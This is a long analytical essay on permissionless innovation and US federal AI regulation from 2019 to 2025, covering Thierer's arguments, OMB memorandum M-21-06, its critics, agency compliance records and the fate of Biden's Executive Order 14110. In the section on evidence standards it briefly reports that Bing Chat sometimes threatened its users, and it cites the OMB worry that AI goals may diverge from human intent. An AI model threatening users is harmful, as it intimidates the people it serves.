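# Permissionless innovation in US federal AI policy, 2019 to 2025

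## What permissionless innovation means

Permissionless innovation is the view in technology policy that people should be free to try new technologies without first asking a public authority, and that governments should step in beforehand only when someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. The phrase became common in arguments about the internet, and American advocates later applied it to drones, driverless cars, medical devices and artificial intelligence. Its possible traces in US federal AI policy include M-21-06, a 2020 White House memorandum that warned against a "precautionary approach"; the "try-first" language of the 2025 AI Action Plan; and attempts that year to override state AI laws. Whether these are traces of the idea depends on what it commits its advocates to, which is hard to tell from the slogan alone.

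### The default and its exception

Adam Thierer gave the best-known statement of the idea in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), which he wrote as a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. He later moved to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. Thierer wrote that people should usually be free "by default" to try out new technologies and ways of doing business, unless someone can make "a compelling case" that an invention will seriously harm society. Otherwise, the invention goes ahead and people deal with any problems later.

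This definition puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict the technology. They must supply the evidence, and without it the case for restriction fails. The definition also sets a standard for that evidence, which must be "compelling". People can agree on who bears the burden and still disagree about how much evidence is enough, and much of the argument about AI is about that second question.

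In the revised edition of *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) insists that his is "not an absolutist position." He writes that precaution may make sense when harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, but generally not when it is improbable, psychic, distant, reversible or trivial. He accepts government restrictions on uranium and bazookas, for example. These criteria conflict when a harm is catastrophic and irreversible but also distant and of unknown probability, which is how many people describe the worst risks of AI. Thierer leaves the decision to benefit-cost analysis, but that method requires probabilities that nobody has for such harms.

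In a talk he posted on the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, Thierer said that he did not coin the phrase and could not find out who used it first. People sometimes credit Grace Hopper, the computer scientist and US Navy rear admiral who remarked that forgiveness is easier to get than permission, but he found no evidence that she used the phrase. Some complaints about needing permission concerned private rights holders rather than regulators. Truth on the Market's *Permissionless innovation does not mean "no contracts required"* (2014) quotes the technology writer Mike Masnick complaining of a "permission culture" in copyright.

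Thierer contrasts permissionless innovation with the precautionary principle, which he describes as the belief that innovations should wait until their developers can prove that they will cause no harm. This is the strongest form of the principle, and hardly any product could satisfy it. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, contains a weaker version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. A regulator who follows the Rio wording may still carry the burden of proof but need not wait for certainty. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of environmentalists wrote in Wisconsin in 1998, is more demanding because it moves the burden onto whoever proposes the new activity, as Reason's *The Luddites' Veto* points out. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025)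 traces the principle's spread from environmental protection to public health and then to dangerous technologies generally, and applies it to AI.

Thierer concedes that the precautionary principle has many versions. This matters more than he acknowledges, because the Rio version overlaps with his own exception to permissionless innovation. An official could cite either one to halt a product on strong but incomplete evidence of irreversible catastrophe. Only the stronger versions, which reverse the burden of proof, directly contradict his position.

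### What the idea leaves open

People most often confuse permissionless innovation with the absence of law. The Internet Society's *Permissionless Innovation* explains that the phrase is not an attack on the rule of law. Thierer relies on contract, property, consumer protection and tort law (which lets people who have been wronged claim compensation). All of these stay in force under his default.

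Deregulation also differs from permissionless innovation, because it removes existing rules, while a permissionless default governs what happens when something new arrives. Thierer favours both. He would let every technology rule lapse after 18 months to two years unless lawmakers renewed it. Where new firms compete with older, regulated ones, he would free the older firms from those rules, which he calls "deregulating down". But a government can keep all its old licences and simply not add new ones, a policy known as forbearance.

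Soft law means voluntary codes, standards and best practices, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework. It is compatible with permissionless innovation because a developer can ignore it and still release a product. The Mercatus Center's *Soft Law* presents it as a way to reconcile permissionless innovation with the concerns of people who want "responsible" innovation. State support for an industry is a separate matter from whether companies need permission, since governments have subsidised nuclear power for decades while licensing every reactor.

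Suppose a small company builds a chatbot that advises tenants. It reads a lease and an eviction notice and explains what the tenant can do and by when. It tells a woman she has ten days to answer a court summons when she has only five. She misses the deadline, the landlord wins by default, and she loses her home.

If the law requires a licence before release, the company must first convince an agency that the chatbot's advice is accurate enough. If the evidence is inconclusive, the chatbot stays off the market. Thierer places licensing on the precautionary side of his scale of responses to risk. A licence requirement might have saved the woman's home, but it would also have left other tenants who cannot afford a lawyer without correct advice while the agency decided.

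Notice before release is harder to classify. The company files a description of the chatbot, perhaps with test results, and then launches. If the law requires only the filing, the regime is permissionless, because the agency cannot stop the launch even if it has doubts. Thierer himself places labelling and transparency on the permissionless side of the scale. If the law adds a waiting period in which the agency may object, the classification depends on what the agency has to show. The regime is still permissionless if the agency must produce evidence of serious harm, but it amounts to licensing if the agency can block the launch merely because the filing failed to reassure it.

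In the central case of permissionless innovation, a company releases a product when it chooses and is subject to ordinary liability afterwards. A person harmed by the product may sue for negligence, and a consumer agency may act if the company overstated the product's accuracy in its advertising. Thierer calls tort law "restitution-based, not permission-based", and this contrast is an important part of his position.

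With release under immunity, the chatbot reaches the market in the same way, but the woman has no claim. This is literally permissionless, since nobody had to ask. But it fits Thierer's full definition badly, because his default includes the promise that people can address problems later, and immunity removes one of the main ways to do so. He does defend one immunity, Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. He argues that a victim should pursue the user who caused the trouble. In the chatbot case there is no such user, because the company's own system composed the advice, so immunity for the company would leave nobody answerable.

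Existing law may already restrict the tenant chatbot. American states allow only licensed lawyers to practise law, and a court might decide that the chatbot is practising it. Thierer (2023), in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, separates technologies that were "born free" of sector rules, such as personal computing, from those "born in regulatory captivity", such as cable television. If the chatbot belongs in the second group, its maker needs deregulation, because a permissionless default for new rules would not remove the existing ones.

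### Five premises and their critics

Thierer bases the default on five claims, which he listed in the same talk on the phrase's origins. Some of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

Thierer begins by claiming that technological innovation is "the single most important determinant of long-term human well-being". Goldfus, in *Permissionless Innovation*, an essay for the Federmann Cyber Security Center in Jerusalem, objects that this confuses means with ends. Growth is worth having for the sake of a flourishing life, and constant tracking of internet users may produce growth without flourishing. Goldfus grants, however, that Thierer also treats innovation as a means, so they disagree less than it seems. A more serious problem is that the claim is about innovation as a whole, while a given rule affects a few products. Some rules may even help innovation. *If Innovation in AI Systematically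 Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that regulation enables it, for instance through sandboxes, in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision. Thierer replies that rules have an opportunity cost, which people underestimate because nobody sees the products a rule prevented. That is true, but it doesn't show whether those products are many or few.

The case for permissionless innovation also relies on trial and error, in which people learn about a technology by using it and adapt as they go. Goldfus answers that effects take time to show and that new technologies now arrive before anyone has studied the last ones. Irreversible harm is a harder problem, because there is no second trial in which to apply the lesson. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions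 before it was destroyed in 1986, a record that helped engineers to neglect the warnings. Thierer can point to his exception for catastrophe, and he adds, quoting the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that steps against one catastrophe can create the risk of another. This is a fair answer for the tenant chatbot, because a mistake that ruins one household can still teach the company to protect the next. It is weaker for catastrophic harm, because the exception helps only if somebody recognises the case in advance, which requires the forecasting that trial and error was supposed to replace.

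Thierer also argues that restriction should be a last resort and that innovations should be treated as "innocent until proven guilty". The law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale take nearly the opposite position on AI, which they call "unlawfulness by default". *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) proposes a more moderate approach that would require certification before deployment for high-risk uses, especially in government, and impose lighter duties elsewhere. The reason for certifying in advance is that remedies after the fact are inadequate when violations are hard to detect or legal immunities block claims.

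In reply, Thierer tells the story of Free World Dialup, an internet telephone service of the early 2000s that asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to confirm that the old telephone rules did not apply to it. The commission took 18 months to agree. Skype's foreign founders had not asked, and by then they had a two-year head start. The story comes from Free World Dialup's own lawyer, Jonathan Askin, so it should be treated with some caution, but it is plausible that delay can ruin a firm even when approval eventually comes. This is a strong argument against slow approval of low-risk products, but a much weaker one against certifying a system that decides, for example, who receives a public benefit.

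Advocates of permissionless innovation want policy to rest on evidence of concrete harm rather than worst-case hypotheticals. This demand has drawn the strongest criticism. AI researchers Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that too high a standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Their example is Bing Chat, a 2023 Microsoft assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the faults but never published a report on the choices that had led to them. If only the developer can inspect a system, and the regulator must have evidence before acting, the developer largely controls whether the regulator can act. The researchers add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by calling for more research.

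Casper and colleagues criticise Rishi Bommasani and his sixteen co-authors, who advocate evidence-based policy, partly because five of the seventeen had industry affiliations that their article did not disclose. But Bommasani and his co-authors ask for a high evidentiary standard only where policy is "highly committal". A duty to disclose test results commits a government to rather little, and it would produce the missing evidence. It could also fit Thierer's default, since he prefers transparency to more restrictive rules when some regulation proves necessary. But he objects to mandatory audits of algorithms, which he compares with reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act that now average more than 600 pages and four and a half years. People who accept the premise can still disagree about how demanding a requirement should be, from a filing that takes a week to an audit that takes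 years.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) treats AI policy as vulnerable to information capture, in which regulated companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they submit. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) takes the danger of capture as a reason to have fewer technology-specific rules, because the largest companies will shape whatever rules there are. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a regulator who waits for evidence from those companies is no less dependent on them.

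Finally, Thierer prefers flexible remedies after the event (ex post) to rigid controls before it (ex ante). This preference combines timing with flexibility, which are separate, since a sandbox is early and flexible and a fixed fine can be late and rigid. Dickinson defends the preference on timing, arguing that legislators cannot gather the scattered, changing knowledge that a good detailed rule would require, that rules are hard to update once made, and that general law on fraud and negligence already covers new technology. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lends further support by arguing that AI systems behave in ways that appear only in use, so no advance list of risks is complete.

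The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI harms are hard to tie to particular design choices, that companies do not publish full information about their risk management, and that model developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. The woman who lost her home would have to show that the wrong date was the fault of the chatbot company, not of the firm that supplied the underlying model or the way she phrased her question. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) raises the possibility that nobody could identify a design defect.

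A defender of ex post remedies can answer by changing who must prove causation in court. The European Commission's proposed AI liability directive, since withdrawn, would have had courts presume causation in some cases unless the defendant disproved it. This rebuttable presumption shifts the burden of proof after harm occurs but leaves the burden before release where Thierer wants it. It is probably the best fix available to him, but it doesn't help when the harm is too diffuse for anyone to sue over or the company has no money to pay.

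### The internet of the 1990s

Thierer's main evidence is historical. In 1982 a handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that commercial email on ARPAnet, the government network from which the internet grew, was illegal. In the 1990s the Clinton administration opened the internet to commerce. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996. In July 1997 the White House published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, whose first principle was that "the private sector should lead", and in 1998 Congress barred discriminatory taxes on the internet. By 2021 the digital economy accounted for $2.41 trillion of value added, 10.3 per cent of US gross domestic product, and eight million jobs. Thierer contrasts this with broadcasting and telephony, where the FCC rationed licences and incumbents used the rules to keep rivals out. The R Street Institute made the same argument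 to the White House in March 2025, citing the European Union as a cautionary example.

The record shows that a lightly regulated sector can grow enormously, but it is much weaker evidence about why it grew. The government had developed the early network, and we cannot observe how the sector would have grown if the United States had licensed websites. Anu Bradford, a law professor whom Dickinson cites, calls the supposed trade-off between digital regulation and innovation a "false choice". Thierer's own account also raises a problem, because he calls Section 230 the linchpin of the growth that followed. If he is right, legal immunity explains some of that growth, and the history does not separately test the regime in his definition, which is free release under ordinary liability.

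Some of the argument applies to AI. People can no more list all the uses of AI now than they could list those of the web in 1995, and paperwork is hardest on small firms in both industries. Other parts apply less well. Section 230 left speakers liable for their own words, but an AI system often produces the words itself. AI products are also used in medicine, lending and housing, where rules requiring permission were in place long before. The older, private sense of permission also becomes relevant again. A newcomer could put up a website without asking the companies that ran the network, but the maker of the tenant chatbot would probably rent a model from a large AI developer and have to accept its terms, even if the government required no permission.

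### Orders, memoranda, rules and statutes

How far a government can put this into practice depends on the legal instrument it uses. A president can use an executive order to instruct federal agencies, within the powers that the Constitution and existing statutes allow. The order can take effect immediately, and a later president can revoke it just as quickly. For example, a president could order the housing department not to propose a licence for tenant chatbots, but could not grant the chatbots' makers immunity from lawsuits by executive order alone.

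A memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews agencies' major draft rules, tells agencies how to use their discretion. Agencies have reason to follow it because OMB can send a draft back. The memorandum places no duty on the chatbot company. Thierer complained in 2016 that some independent agencies, among them the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission, did not have to submit their rules to OMB for review.

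An agency rule binds companies, but the agency needs a statute that authorises it, must normally publish a draft and consider public comments, and may have to defend the rule in court. Repealing a rule usually takes the same slow process. A federal statute, which Congress passes and the president normally signs, can do the most. It can create a licensing agency or forbid one, grant immunity, and override state law, which is the subject of the preemption disputes. Only another statute, or a court that finds it unconstitutional, can undo it.

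The federal policy of 2019 and 2020 took the form of an executive order, issued in February 2019, and a memorandum, M-21-06. Both address agencies rather than companies, and neither mentions permissionless innovation. The R Street Institute praised the January 2020 version of the memorandum for not presuming innovators guilty, but R Street advocates permissionless innovation, so its praise is weak evidence that the doctrine shaped the policy. Any influence has to appear in what the documents instruct agencies to do, especially in who must produce evidence about an AI product and what happens when nobody can.

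## Putting the burden of proof on regulators, 2019 to 2020

### The order of February 2019

President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 13859* on 11 February 2019, launching what he called the American AI Initiative. Only a small part of the order concerns regulation. Its provisions on research, education and technical standards do not affect whether a company needs permission to release a product. Trump told agencies that fund research to make AI a budget priority, to open more federal data and models to outside researchers, and to give AI projects more time on government supercomputers. He told agencies that award educational grants to favour AI in their fellowship programmes, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to plan the government's part in writing technical standards.

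Section 6 of the order gave OMB 180 days to publish a draft memorandum on how agencies should approach regulating AI, take comments, and issue the final version. Agencies with regulatory powers then had another 180 days to send OMB their plans for complying.

Trump asked for protections wherever he asked for fewer barriers. The memorandum was to consider ways to reduce barriers to the use of AI "while protecting civil liberties, privacy, American values," and national security. One of the order's five principles calls for fewer barriers to "safe testing and deployment". Another calls for public trust, because Americans will not get the full benefit of AI without it. Because the order does not specify who has to prove what, supporters of permissionless innovation and supporters of licensing could both accept it.

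OMB took up that question in its *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020), published in January 2020. It issued the final text, M-21-06, on 17 November, 15 months after the deadline and two weeks after the election that Trump lost.

### How an agency was to decide

In *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, OMB director Russell Vought (2020) in effect described a procedure for agencies across the main text and technical appendix, though he did not number the steps. Suppose the housing department wanted a rule for the tenant chatbot described earlier and had the statutory power to make one.

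The department would begin by stating the problem, which might be a market failure (tenants cannot tell good legal advice from bad), uncertainty in existing rules, or a matter such as privacy or discrimination. Whatever the problem, the department would have to show a "clear public policy need for Federal regulation". Next it would ask whether federal, state or local law already deals with the problem, or whether private parties might. If consumer protection law and the state rules on who may practise law were enough, the department could stop.

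If they are not enough, the department compares the chatbot with whatever it would replace. Many tenants would otherwise get no advice at all, and Vought told agencies that where no current system exists for comparison, they should count the risks and costs of doing without the AI system. The department then estimates the benefits and costs of each possible rule, in money and in physical units such as wrongful evictions avoided. It describes in words whatever it cannot measure, and it considers who gains and who loses.

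Agencies also had to consider alternatives to a rule. Vought listed policy guidance, pilot programmes that waive existing rules for a trial, voluntary standards written largely by industry, and other voluntary frameworks. Agencies were to consider a new rule only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary. Even then, they were to prefer performance rules to design rules. A performance rule might limit how often a chatbot may misstate a deadline.

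The agency carries the burden of proof throughout this procedure. Unless it shows both that a problem exists and that a rule would do more good than harm, it makes no rule and the chatbot stays on the market, which is close to Thierer's default.

But most of the procedure is much older than AI policy. Vought took it from executive orders that Bill Clinton signed in 1993 and Barack Obama signed in 2011, and he acknowledged that his principles reflect longstanding practice. An agency proposing a rule on ladders would have gone through nearly the same steps. So the procedure is poor evidence that permissionless innovation influenced the White House. Better evidence would have to come from what Vought added for AI.

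He also said that agencies must avoid actions that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth" and should assess how any rule would affect that growth. They must not take a "precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard". If an AI application reduces a risk that people would otherwise face, regulations "presumably should permit that application".

M-21-06 bans only the strongest form of the precautionary principle, so an official who followed the weaker version in the Rio Declaration could have complied with the memo. Elsewhere Vought warned against "unnecessarily precautionary" rules, which implies that some precaution is necessary.

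Abigail Slater, then an executive at Fox Corporation, made a stronger claim about the policy. In *Will the White House's AI Policies Lead to Permissionless Innovation?*, published in The Regulatory Review, she called the January draft a "clear win" for permissionless innovation, which she defined as releasing products without prior approval from regulators. By that definition she overstated the case, because neither the draft nor the final version removed any approval requirements. A company that needed a regulator's approval for a medical device in 2019 still needed it in 2021. Her claim better describes how agencies were to treat proposals for new rules. Slater also thought that competition with China was an important reason for the policy, and the final text does warn that excessive precaution could cause the country to lose its lead in AI. The White House might have adopted a similar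 policy for that reason alone, even without knowing of Thierer's work.

Vought also wrote that agencies could, in some circumstances, use their powers against "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative State laws" that stood in the way of a national market, but that they should consider forgoing regulation where a uniform national standard was not essential. These two pieces of advice conflict, because an agency usually has to make a federal rule to displace state law, and forgoing regulation generally leaves the states free to act. M-21-06 itself displaced no state law, and the passage is important mainly as an early sign of the argument behind the attempts at preemption in 2025.

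### What cuts the other way

Half of the memorandum's ten principles could also appear in a document that favors more regulation. Under the principle on fairness, agencies should consider whether an AI application produces discriminatory outcomes, and also whether it discriminates less than the people it replaces. Under the principle on disclosure, they may require companies to tell users when AI is in use, in language the public can understand. Under the principle on safety and security, agencies should consider safety throughout design, development and operation, starting well before anyone has been harmed.

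In the principle on flexibility, Vought wrote that targeted "conformity assessment schemes" would be essential to protect health, safety and privacy. Conformity assessment means checking that a product has the characteristics a standard requires, and an agency can demand the check before release. Vought preferred private and voluntary programmes where they would be enough, but a government committed to release without permission would be unlikely to call such schemes essential.

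The appendix adds a tiered approach to risk. For lower-risk applications, an agency can rely on disclosure or consumer education, or do nothing. For higher-risk ones, it should consider the effect on individuals, whether back-up systems exist, what controls are available when the AI fails, and how anyone would detect and repair the failure. Vought also warned that when people delegate decisions to AI, its pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent", which researchers call the alignment problem. He proposed no special rule for this, writing that existing approaches to risk remain relevant, though the kind of AI in use might place new demands on them.

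Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, presented the guidance as a form of regulation. In a statement quoted in FedScoop's *'Avoid a precautionary approach' when regulating AI applications, OMB tells agencies* (2020), he said the United States was taking the lead to "set the regulatory rules of the road for artificial intelligence." The law firm Wiley, in *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition*, described a "relatively light touch approach" but also saw signs that more regulation might follow in some areas.

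### From the January draft to the final text

The final text keeps the draft's overall direction, and its passage on state laws is unchanged. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Finalizes AI Regulatory Framework and Directs Agencies to Develop Plans* (2020) treats the two texts as consistent, but the changes between them show what OMB chose to add after reading public comments.

Several of the changes demanded more of regulators. The final text includes a presumption in favour of AI that reduces risk and asks agencies to show a clear public policy need. The January version, Vought (2020), also titled *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, contained neither provision. The final text also tells agencies to avoid mandates on companies "that would harm innovation", and to set up ways for industry to ask how existing rules apply to AI.

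Other changes favoured regulation. The draft named risks to privacy, individual rights, autonomy and civil liberties, and the final text added risks to public health, safety and security. It also stated that rules that reduce accidents can help an industry grow by building public trust, and that "narrowly tailored and evidence-based regulations" could help American companies compete. The draft had called forbearance potentially appropriate, and the final text added the qualifier "in some cases". The final text also required agencies to publish their plans, which the draft had only asked them to send to OMB.

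OMB also dropped a few things from the draft, including a reminder that training data must be good enough for the intended use and an explicit exclusion of "strong" or "general" AI. The draft had called such AI theoretical and described it as including systems that can handle a wide variety of tasks as well as a person can. The final text, M-21-06, keeps the focus on "narrow" AI, meaning systems that perform specialised tasks, and gives agencies no guidance on anything broader. The leading models of 2026 are hard to call narrow, since they write software, prove theorems and give legal advice.

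The memorandum covers only AI developed and used outside the federal government. Vought addressed it to independent regulators too, including those whose rules OMB did not review. It binds agencies only as far as the law permits, so an agency must still license something if Congress has ordered it to. Trump's order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not have sued an agency merely for ignoring the order.

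### When an AI tool makes fewer errors

The presumption in favour of AI that reduces risk is the closest the memorandum comes to permissionless innovation, but its effect depends heavily on how an agency applies it. Suppose pharmacists who check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations make 500 serious errors per 100,000 prescriptions, and a company offers an AI tool that makes 400. The tool reduces the risk by a fifth, so any relevant regulation should presumably permit it. An agency that required the tool to make no more than 50 errors, or none, would be setting the kind of standard that Vought forbade, and patients would suffer the extra 100 errors in the meantime.

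Now suppose the tool can also fail in a way that pharmacists cannot. Over the same 100,000 prescriptions, there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that a faulty update corrupts records across the country and does as much harm as 2,000,000 ordinary errors. The expected harm from this failure is 2,000,000 divided by 10,000, or the equivalent of 200 ordinary errors. Adding the tool's 400 ordinary errors gives 600, more than the pharmacists' 500, so the presumption no longer applies.

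The answer depends on the chance of such a failure. If it is 1 in 20,000, the expected total is exactly 500 and the two processes do equally well. If it is 1 in 40,000, the expected total is 450 and the tool again does better. Ordinary testing cannot tell these cases apart. To show by trial alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance is below 1 in 20,000, the company would need about 60,000 independent runs of 100,000 prescriptions, or six billion prescriptions, without a single such failure. Any earlier estimate has to be based on how the company tests its updates, what back-ups exist and how often it has come close to disaster, and most of that information belongs to the company.

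No sentence in M-21-06 directly assigns the burden of proof. An agency proposing a rule must explain the need for it and use the best available information, so in practice the agency must show that the rare failure is likely enough to matter. If it cannot, there is no new rule and pharmacies can buy the tool. The company doesn't need the presumption when no rule stands in its way, so it doesn't have to prove that the tool lessens risk, though the presumption applies only if the tool does so and could be read to require proof from whoever relies on it. Only an earlier statute that requires approval before sale shifts the burden to the company.

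Vought did allow agencies to describe in words a cost that they could not quantify. He also told them to look for risks of "unacceptable harm, or harm that has expected costs greater than expected benefits", and the "or" suggests that a harm can be unacceptable even when the expected-cost calculation favours the product. But he warned against "hazard-based" rules, which respond to what a product could do regardless of how likely it is. A rule based on a catastrophe of unknown probability looks a lot like a hazard-based rule. Given this mixed guidance, OMB's reviewers could have either accepted or rejected such a rule.

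### The Brookings criticism

In December 2020 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published the most substantial criticism of the memorandum, *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*. The paper begins by praising the memorandum's focus on particular sectors and uses of AI, its attention to degrees of risk and its reliance on standards bodies. It also finds the ten principles consistent with what leading experts on AI ethics recommend.

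Brookings argued that OMB had turned the principles into a checklist that agencies must complete before making any new rule on AI, which suggested an intention to stop rules before they started. It also argued that OMB had played down the harms. OMB wrote in the memorandum that many AI applications raise no novel issues. Brookings replied that many others do, by making discrimination systematic, enabling large-scale corporate surveillance and making decisions harder to understand or challenge. Agencies already had work to do on medical devices that change as they receive new data, hiring software and driverless cars.

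Brookings also worried that the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews draft rules, had a small staff that might not understand AI well enough to judge AI rules. OIRA reviews rules with an economic impact above $100 million and rules that raise novel legal or policy issues, and many AI rules would fall into the second group.

The best reply is in the memorandum itself, under which agencies must apply the ten principles to non-regulatory approaches as well as to rules. Several of the principles require agencies to look for the harms that Brookings listed. A benefit-cost analysis counts the harm that a rule would prevent, so an agency with good evidence of discrimination can use the analysis to justify acting. Agencies had also issued thousands of rules over decades while doing much the same analysis, so requiring it does not amount to a ban.

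This reply answers the charge that OMB left harms out, but it is less successful on the burden of proof. An agency that wants to act must explain the need, compare alternatives and estimate costs, but Vought required no similar analysis from an agency that decides to do nothing. The template for agency plans likewise has tables for existing rules that hold AI back and for planned regulatory actions, but none for harms that no rule yet addresses. Brookings was therefore right that the procedure favours the status quo. Whether that is a fault depends on how often the status quo is dangerous, which Thierer and his critics have long disagreed about.

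### The plans due on 17 May 2021

Brookings thought the agency plans might be the memorandum's most valuable contribution, because officials appointed by the incoming president, Joe Biden, could use them to prepare better rules. However, few agencies published plans.

For *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) searched for the agencies' plans in October and November 2022. Nobody had published a list of the agencies that Trump's order covered, so they compiled their own list of 41, including the cabinet departments, 19 independent regulators and the US Agency for International Development (USAID). For each agency, they checked the web address where OMB had said the plan should appear, and searched the web, the agency's own site and the government's AI portal. They found plans from five agencies, or 12 per cent, a year and a half after the deadline.

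The five came from the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency, and USAID. Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes that gave it some authority over AI, ten regulatory barriers and four planned regulatory actions. The Energy Department's entire response, in *M-21-06* (2021), was that it "has no information". The agencies with no published plan included the Department of Transportation, which oversees aviation and car safety, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development.

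Lawrence and colleagues could see only what agencies had made public. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, had better access. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review of 23 large civilian agencies, GAO told four of them (Agriculture, Homeland Security, Interior and Transportation) to review their authority over AI and send OMB a plan. That list is much shorter, but the two findings are compatible, because some of the 41 agencies may have sent OMB a plan without publishing it, filed one after November 2022, or fallen outside the order. Transportation submitted its plan in April 2024, almost three years late. The other three promised theirs for December 2024, but according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), none had carried out its recommendations by July 2025.

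Part of the explanation is that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy helped decide which agencies the order covered but never told them. When GAO recommended that it do so, the office refused, saying the order required it only to designate the agencies, not to notify them. FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI* quotes GAO's finding that some agencies didn't know they had been designated and so were unsure what they had to do.

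Lawrence and colleagues attribute the poor record mainly to a shortage of expertise, staff and leadership, made worse by vague instructions. They do not rule out that agencies gave less weight to a policy issued at the end of a presidency. Neither explanation suggests that officials rejected the memorandum's view of regulation. But the record makes it hard to credit M-21-06 with much influence on what agencies did, since outsiders cannot distinguish an agency that followed the memorandum carefully and decided against a rule from one that never read it.

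OMB does not appear to have withdrawn the memorandum, M-21-06. GAO was still pressing agencies to comply with it in 2024, although Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 took a more active approach to AI risk. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that July GAO still counted M-21-06 among the sources of current requirements for federal agencies.

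## Removing federal barriers in 2025

With M-21-06, the White House had tried to keep agencies from making needless new rules. In 2025 it turned to existing rules and guidance. An agency can decline to make a rule by doing nothing, but repealing one that binds companies usually takes the same slow process as making it, and whoever wants the change carries the burden of proof. That burden had protected AI developers from new rules in 2020, but in 2025 it made old rules harder for Trump's officials to repeal. Trump could withdraw executive orders and guidance much more quickly, and most of Joe Biden's actions on AI took those forms.

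### What Biden required of companies

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructs federal agencies. He told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for testing AI systems, the Energy Department to build tools for judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and the Treasury to publish advice for banks on cybersecurity. Companies did not have to follow any of this advice to release their products.

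Section 4.2 of Biden's order contains the main duties on private companies. Biden told the Commerce Department to demand reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", which are large, general models that could seriously endanger security or public health. Commerce was to do this under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Developers had to report their training plans, their precautions against theft of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a system to find its faults. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. Commerce also had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

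Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the reporting duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, and to clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that capacity could perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days, if it ran at its theoretical maximum throughout. The company behind the tenant chatbot would have had nothing to report, because it rents its model from a larger developer.

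A developer whose model failed every red-team test had to report the failure but could still release the model, because Biden gave Commerce no power to stop it. These rules were therefore a filing requirement rather than a licence under the test set out earlier, and were compatible with permissionless innovation.

The argument that Biden's order was precautionary rests mostly on what it might have led to. Biden wanted developers and agencies to reduce the risks of AI systems "before they are put to use", and he told officials to work towards making safety guidelines compulsory for operators of critical infrastructure. Trump's advisers later wrote that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", more or less conceding that it had not created one.

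### What the revocation changed

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), lists it among 78 presidential actions he revoked together.

Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Its operative sections start a review, although Trump wrote in it that he was revoking certain AI policies. Three White House advisers were to identify actions taken under Biden's order that might hinder American "global AI dominance". Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, and to grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime. The advisers also had 180 days to write an action plan.

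Dominance is a different standard from the permissionless default, under which Thierer would allow a restriction only if someone had made a compelling case for it. An official following Trump's order would instead consider whether the restriction held America back, and could keep a licensing rule if it held China back more.

Little changed for companies that week. Commerce had proposed a reporting rule for developers in September 2024 and a rule for cloud companies in January 2024, but it had finalised neither, and Trump's general freeze on new rules halted both. For this reason, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation judged the immediate effect limited in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?* Agencies also lost their instructions for unfinished work, though little remained. The law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's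 AI EO* (2025) that the Biden administration had reported that agencies had met their goals apart from a few 2025 deadlines.

NIST's finished guidance remained available. The AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models, continued because Commerce had created it under its own powers, though it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing power also continued. Trump at first left in place two orders that Biden had signed in January 2025, one on data centres and one on cybersecurity.

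The AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025, a separate export regulation, came closer to a permission requirement than any other Biden measure. It restricted exports of advanced chips to most countries by default and added a new control on the weights of certain closed models. The law firm Thompson Hine (2025) reported that Commerce announced on 13 May that it was rescinding the rule, two days before some of its requirements were due to take effect. Commerce also told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to the firm.

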